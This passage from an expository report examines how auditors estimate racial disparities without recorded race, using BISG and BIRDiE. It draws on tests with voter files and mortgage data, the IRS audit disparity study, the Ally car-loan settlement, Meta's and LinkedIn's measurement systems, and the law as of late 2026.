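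The researchers also estimated party registration separately for people who voted in 2020 and people who did not. BIRDiE again performed much better than the other methods, whose errors for Black voters all exceeded 10 points. An auditor could use the same approach to compare approval rates among borrowers who repaid. Among people of the same race and place, surname would then need to be unrelated to repayment as well as to approval.

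To test the assumption about surnames, the researchers sorted names into nine groups, such as names common among earlier or later European immigrants. Some groups differed in party registration even after accounting for race and county, but most of the correlations between surname group and registration were only about 0.01. Allowing for the surname groups changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 at most. These checks support the method for party registration in North Carolina, but they would not detect a link between individual surnames and outcomes within a group.

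### Newer tests of the surname approach

*ℓBISG* reports another test of BIRDiE, on one million voters each from the 2026 voter files of Florida and North Carolina. The test was mainly meant to compare standard BISG probabilities with probabilities based on a language model's lists of typical surnames. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai estimated the Democratic share of each racial group in every county and checked the estimates against self-reported race.

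With the surname lists, the average bias for Black voters was 2.3 percentage points in Florida and 2.6 in North Carolina. The lists' typical county error for White voters was within 0.1 points of standard BISG's. For Asian voters, it was larger than BISG's by 0.7 points in Florida and 1.6 in North Carolina, probably because the list of Asian surnames was so imprecise. For Black voters, it was 0.4 points larger in Florida and 1.0 points smaller in North Carolina.

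Adding first names to the lists reduced the average bias for Black voters to 0.8 points in Florida and 1.4 in North Carolina. But adding them to standard BISG increased the typical county error for Black voters in both states. First names usually make predictions of race more accurate, so this is another case where a more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate. One possible reason is that parents choose first names, so they can be more closely related to social class than surnames are. Another is that the public tables of first names by race may be less reliable, which would make the probabilities less well calibrated.

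Mortgage data provide a partial test of the approach in lending. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, regressed approval on each applicant's full set of group probabilities. In their notation, Φ is a table with one row of probabilities per applicant, Y is the list of decisions, and the estimated approval rates are

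β = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

This is the regression on several group probabilities that Kurbucz also used. It requires that the information used to predict race have no link to approval among people of the same race. An address probably doesn't meet this condition, because richer areas have higher approval rates. Fisher and colleagues therefore predicted race from surname alone and adjusted the starting probabilities for the racial make-up of each income band. Leaving out the address makes the race classifier less accurate and the estimate more variable, but it removes one source of statistical bias.

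The researchers tested this method on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, some of which they simulated. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for soft re-weighting with standard starting probabilities. The comparison changed both the estimation method and the starting probabilities, so the improvement of about 80% can't be attributed to the regression alone. Public mortgage records lack surnames. If the researchers generated surnames from race, the surnames would be unrelated to approval within each race, and the test could not show whether the same holds for real applicants. All three researchers were affiliated with Stratyfy, a company that works on fair lending.

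### Results side by side

A dash means that the study plots the gaps without stating their size.

| Records and gap | Proxy variables | Method | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage approvals, White–Black and White–Hispanic (Chen and colleagues) | Census tract | Hard | – | Too large |
| | | Soft | – | Too small |
| US mortgage approvals, White–Asian or Pacific Islander (Chen and colleagues) | Census tract | Hard | – | Too large or too small |
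| | | Soft | – | Slightly too small |
| Predicted turnout in six states, Black–other (Elzayn and colleagues) | Names and block group | Soft and regression bracket | – | Bracket contained the true gap |
| Democratic registration in North Carolina, Black–White (*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*) | Surname and block | Soft | 54.6 points | 24.1 points |
| | | Hard | 54.6 points | 32.5 points |
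| | | BIRDiE | 54.6 points | 47.9 and 48.5 points |

### Why the direction of the error changes

Hard labels understated the gap in party registration by 40%, but in the test by Xin and colleagues they overstated the gap in car insurance premiums by 29%. Both tests used North Carolina voters and predicted race from names and addresses, so neither the state nor the general type of classifier explains the difference.

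The outcomes are a better explanation. The premiums were averages for each ZIP code, and hard labels tend to miss Black voters in mostly White areas, so the estimate includes price differences between areas. Party registration depends much more on race within an area, so wrong labels mainly make the two groups look more alike. *ℓBISG* proves that hard labels always shrink the gap within a place if BIRDiE's assumption about surnames holds there.

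Mortgage approvals have both features. The effect of location was stronger in the national records of 2011 and 2012, but the relative size of the two effects could differ at another lender. A lender with a single nationwide pricing rule based on credit history might depend less on location than one that sets prices by ZIP code. Changing the threshold can also change the relative size of the effects, as it did in the mortgage data.

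Soft re-weighting erred more consistently. It understated the gap in both mortgage approvals and party registration, because the group with the higher rate overall also had the higher rate among neighbours. This pattern is common but not guaranteed. The size of the error can also differ greatly between groups in the same records, and it was tiny for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

Regression is even less predictable. Fisher and colleagues describe a simulation by Pace (2021) in which regression correctly measured a fee that depended directly on the borrower's race, but gave a clearly wrong answer when the fee depended on the median income of the borrower's neighbourhood.

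These results are also of limited use for audits of other populations. Voter files with self-reported race come mostly from southern states, which have an unusual history and pattern of settlement. They cover registered voters who gave their race, while an audit might cover credit card applicants or hospital patients. People also choose their party registration, so estimating it accurately does not show that a method will work for decisions a lender's model makes about them.

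## Audits of systems in use

Auditors of a system in use rarely have complete demographic labels. The most thorough field audit examined US tax enforcement. The researchers obtained recorded race for some taxpayers in one state and used it to test their estimates. Regulators who audited car lenders had no recorded race data to test theirs against. Technology companies have started to collect demographic labels through surveys.

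### Race and US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so it cannot use race to choose whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues, a team from universities, the Treasury and the IRS, investigated whether it still audits Black taxpayers more often. They studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,627 audits. Being audited is an unfavourable outcome, so a positive gap here means that the IRS audits Black taxpayers more.

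The researchers estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black, using the version of BISG that adds first names. They had racial data for the filer's first name, surname and census block group for 73% of returns, and used whichever of these were available for the rest. The average probability was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population. They then calculated the soft estimate and the regression estimate of the gap.

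| Taxpayers | Estimate | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Soft | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 |
| All | Regression | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 |
| EITC claimants | Soft | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 |
| EITC claimants | Regression | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 |
| Others | Soft | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| Others | Regression | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.18 |

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a payment to low- and middle-income workers that rises with the number of children they support. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014.

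If the true gap lies between the two estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The bracketing theorem guarantees that the gap lies in that range if the theorem's two covariances have the same sign, and the researchers expected both to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married than other people with similar names and addresses, and unmarried claimants may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Among Black taxpayers, those with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher at some low incomes.

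The researchers also tried the method of Kallus and colleagues, which makes no assumption about the signs. The range it gave was too wide to tell whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

### Testing the estimates in North Carolina

To check the signs of the two covariances, Treasury economists matched tax records by name and address with North Carolina's voter file, which lists race. They found a unique match for 47% of the records and tested the covariances on 1.6 million taxpayers. Both were clearly positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

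Soft re-weighting can miss a large part of a gap. The first covariance, between being Black and being audited among people with similar probabilities of being Black, averaged 0.000576. About 20% of the sample was Black, so the variance of group membership was about 0.157. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives an error of 0.37 percentage points. The true gap in the sample was 0.84 points, so with calibrated probabilities the soft estimate would have been about 0.47 points, a little more than half the true gap.

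After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population, its true gap was 1.28 points. That is near the upper end of the national range, which suggests, but does not prove, that the soft estimate of 0.81 is conservative. Weighting cannot make one state's registered voters fully representative of the US population.

The evidence for the upper limit is weaker for people who did not claim the EITC, because the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero for them. The gap calculated from recorded race was 0.20 points in the sample and 0.27 after weighting, both above the national regression estimate of 0.18. The North Carolina data also did not support the upper limit for married couples claiming the EITC jointly or for some high-income taxpayers.

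With a threshold of 50%, the attribute classifier labeled 87% of the North Carolina sample correctly but identified only 68% of Black taxpayers. Predicting race from the block group alone, a weaker method, gave a national range of 0.70 to 1.74 points for the gap, about twice as wide as the range with names. A third method, which relaxed BISG's independence assumption and covered 1.4 million returns, gave 1.02 to 1.55 points. The choice of classifier affected the estimated size of the gap but not its direction.

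With so many returns, sampling error was tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the soft estimate ran from 0.81 to 0.82. Allowing for random error in the name and census tables widened the interval to between 0.73 and 0.91. An audit of millions of people can therefore look far more precise than it is if its confidence interval leaves out error in the race probabilities.

In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) linked tax data to records of race and ethnicity and found that the same type of classifier gives non-White people too high a probability of being White. Estimates based on it understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the EITC. Their test concerned the credit itself, so it does not directly measure the error in audit rates, but the error they found is in the same direction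 as the soft estimate's error in North Carolina.

### Why the IRS audited Black claimants more often

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. In the main calculation, this accounts for about a fifth of the overall racial gap in audit rates, and racial differences in audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73%. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the second share between 32% and 83%.

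An automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It applies rules and risk scores to tax returns and other records, such as birth and custody data. According to public documents, it is meant to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to.

To test whether Black claimants were audited more because they underreported more tax, the researchers used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Ordinary audits were unsuitable because they reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose. Among claimants who underreported similar amounts, the estimated audit rate was still higher for Black claimants.

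They then simulated other ways of choosing which returns to audit, while keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at about 1.45%. Some simulations used a random forest to predict errors, and others used the errors that the random audits had found, which the IRS could not know before an audit.

| Basis for choosing returns | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
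| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Known overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Known total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The system's goal affected the racial disparity in audits more than its accuracy did. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that the researchers estimate is more common among Black claimants. Large amounts of underreported tax come mainly from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately non-Black. Credits have a legal maximum but hidden income does not, so a system that looks for the most underreported tax prioritizes business owners.

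Prediction errors probably added to the gap. In a simulation with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap was 1.08 points, compared with 1.95 in the actual audits. The birth records the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Changing the goal would be expensive because an audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC audits. The researchers estimate that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost.

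All the group rates in this table are soft estimates. Regression gave the same pattern, but the researchers could do only limited checks of these figures against recorded race because few of the randomly audited claimants were also in the North Carolina sample.

### What the IRS did about it

In a May 2023 reply to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, IRS commissioner Werfel stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate of audit rates by race, but wrote that the agency's initial findings also pointed to higher rates for Black taxpayers. In September, the IRS (2023) reported that its internal work had validated the study's general findings. The agency promised far fewer audits of EITC claims and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

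The internal work by the IRS and the Treasury provides only limited confirmation, because it also used predicted race (Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity, *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee*, 2024). Repeating an analysis with the same kind of classifier can catch calculation mistakes, but any statistical bias from the classifier will recur.

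*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, identified further problems in the IRS's system for selecting audits. Some risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS also counted an audit as successful if the taxpayer never answered its letters, and its officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to answer. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could choose people who are likely to ignore a letter over people who owe tax. GAO made six recommendations and lists them all as open, with IRS replies from January 2025.

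The advisory committee's subcommittee could not tell from the available data whether the changes would reduce the gap. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and planned to pilot two machine learning models, one to find invalid credit claims and the other to find false business expenses. One of the pilots was already running. The IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap and considered it too early to publish its first analysis of the new scores by race. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

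The effect of the new models would be hard to isolate even with annual figures, because the agency was cutting EITC audits at the same time and then lost thousands of auditors and other staff. The agency's audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

### Car loans and the Ally settlement

Government agencies have also used predicted race to determine how much a company had to pay. When a car dealer arranges a loan, the lender sets a minimum interest rate based on the buyer's credit, and the dealer can add a markup. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice accused the lender Ally of letting dealers charge higher markups to Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty.

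Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agencies calculated BISG probabilities and entered them directly into a regression of the markup. They estimated that, compared with similar White borrowers, Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more.

Critics argued that these estimated gaps were too large. Lenders cited the industry-funded mortgage study, which had found that BISG overestimated gaps, and Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee accused the CFPB of knowing about the problem. The CFPB replied that BISG predicts race better than surname or address alone. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a better attribute classifier can still lead to an overestimate of the gap.

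Regression would measure the markup gap correctly if dealers charged Black customers more regardless of name and neighbourhood, but would overstate it if dealers in mostly Black areas charged all their customers more. The agencies could not check which was closer to the truth because they had no sample of Ally borrowers with recorded race.

The auditors could also have reported a soft estimate to show how much the result depended on the method. The two estimates would still not have been guaranteed to bracket the true value, because nobody had tested the signs of the covariances among car buyers.

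Compensation was also difficult because payments go to particular people, whereas a gap between groups can be estimated from totals. In the CFPB's own mortgage data, hard labels missed many Black applicants, and the probabilities overstated their total number. A similar overcount among car buyers would have inflated the estimated number of people owed money, even if the estimated markup was right.

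In 2018, Congress overturned the CFPB's 2013 guidance on dealer markups, but this did not settle the statistical dispute.

### Advertising, professional networks and holiday rentals

Meta uses predicted race both to measure its advertising system and to adjust it. The system uses machine learning to decide which users in an advertiser's eligible audience see an advertisement. After the US government accused Meta of housing discrimination, the company agreed in 2022 to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. According to Elzayn and colleagues' paper on fairness metrics, this correction uses a form of BISG to compare the racial makeup of the people who see an advertisement with that of the eligible audience.

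The Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the difference between the two audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race and ethnicity. An outside reviewer was to check Meta's compliance, and the court's oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

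These percentages measure how often the measured difference is small, not how accurate the measurement is. Suppose BISG gives each of 100 eligible users a 50% probability of being Black, and 50 of them are Black. If the system shows an advertisement only to the 50 White users, everyone who sees it still has an estimated 50% probability of being Black. The measured difference is zero, although no Black user sees the advertisement. A system that corrects itself using BISG can remove differences between neighbourhoods without removing differences between people who live in the same neighbourhood.

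Self-reported labels could reveal such a failure. Meta began working with the polling company YouGov to ask users for their race outside Meta's platform. The arrangement uses secure multiparty computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without sharing individual records with each other.

LinkedIn's researchers published a similar design in 2024 for measuring whether its AI systems work equally well for US members of different races. It combines BISG with a survey of a small sample of members who stated their race. The system computes on encrypted data and adds random noise to the results so that they reveal very little about any one member. LinkedIn can use the survey to correct BISG for its members, who may differ from other people with the same surnames and addresses. But the survey answers come from volunteers, and the noise affects the results most for small groups.

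Airbnb uses human judgement instead of an attribute classifier to audit its bookings. In a project that it began in 2020 with the civil rights group Color Of Change, people at an outside organisation record the race they perceive from guests' first names and profile photographs. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as White succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%.

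Perceived race can differ from the race a guest would report. This is partly an advantage for this audit because a host who discriminates responds to a name or a face. A reviewer's impression may therefore be closer to what influenced the host than the guest's own answer. Perceived race would be less suitable for auditing a tax or credit model that does not use photographs.

### What an audit without true labels cannot settle

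The tax study had race records for a sample of the taxpayers it covered, but the public evidence about Ally included no comparable sample. Without one, auditors cannot tell from the data whether their estimate is too high or too low.

Tracking the estimate over time does not solve the problem either. Suppose the lender in the town with two neighbourhoods stops favouring group a over neighbours from group b, but still approves 77 people in North and 23 in South. The true gap falls from 30 points to 21.6, while the soft estimate stays at 21.6, so an auditor would conclude that the reform had achieved nothing. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that the gap had narrowed, if a lender equalised approvals between neighbourhoods but started to discriminate within them.

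The IRS plans to review its new models using the methods of academic studies. The North Carolina test showed that both covariances were positive under the 2014 selection system. A model designed to detect false business expenses would select different people, and one of the covariances could become negative. The IRS would therefore need to repeat the test with each new model before treating the soft and regression estimates as limits on the gap.

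Even an accurate estimate of the gap would not show its cause. The tax researchers could identify the system's goal as a cause because they had results from random audits and could see much of the data that the IRS used. An outside auditor with only decisions and names would have found the gap but could not have explained it.

### Is it wrong to infer race or gender?

Some people object to predicting group membership at all, even accurately. A customer who declined to state their race may not want a company to predict it. Wrong labels can be insulting. A file of predicted races could leak, or a company could use it to decide whom to charge more.

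One reply is that an audit needs only group totals, not a prediction of each person's group. Quantification methods estimate those totals directly, and Zhu and colleagues prefer weak attribute classifiers for the same reason. Both approaches reduce what an auditor learns about individuals, but the calculation usually still starts from each person's name and address.

Keeping the audit strictly separate from the decisions offers further protection. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched the voter records in a secure environment, left out information about voting and party, and gave the rest of the team only anonymised results. Werfel also promised that the IRS would never use race probabilities to select individual taxpayers, but taxpayers have to trust the IRS to keep that promise. The technical protections at Meta and LinkedIn require less trust, though users still have to rely on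 the companies to apply them properly.

Voluntary surveys address consent most directly because people choose whether to answer. But volunteers are not a random sample, so a company using a survey to check its predictions of group membership would have to examine who answered.

Refusing to measure race also does harm. A subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity concluded that the lack of race data had made it harder for the IRS to find and correct the gap in audits, and it recommended collecting the data. The harm to taxpayers from years of undetected extra audits has to be weighed against the harm of estimating their race when nobody uses the estimate to make decisions about them. That argument is strongest when the fairness audit leads to a change, and much weaker when an organisation calculates race probabilities and does nothing with the result.

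### The law in late 2026

In US law, a rule has a disparate impact if it formally treats everyone alike but disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Audits that use predicted race mostly produce evidence of disparate impact, because they show a difference in results without showing intent.

Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in ending disparate impact enforcement. The CFPB, whose use of BISG made the method standard in lending, has also withdrawn long-standing protections against lending discrimination. According to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, one of the country's oldest civil rights groups has filed the second lawsuit to overturn that change.

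*As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislators had passed a bill to strengthen enforcement of anti-discrimination law in lending and housing. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court allowed in 2015. Lenders therefore still have reasons to audit themselves, even though federal examiners now have less reason to audit them.

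European law protects sensitive data by default, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data, including ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

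The permission also matters for predicted attributes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic have the same protection as data that state it, so ethnicity probabilities calculated from names are probably protected too. Sex is not on the EU's list of specially protected data, so an audit by sex is legally simpler. Photographs are harder to use because the AI Act bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data. The Act makes an exception for labelling lawfully obtained datasets, and an auditor who predicted race from faces would have to stay within it.
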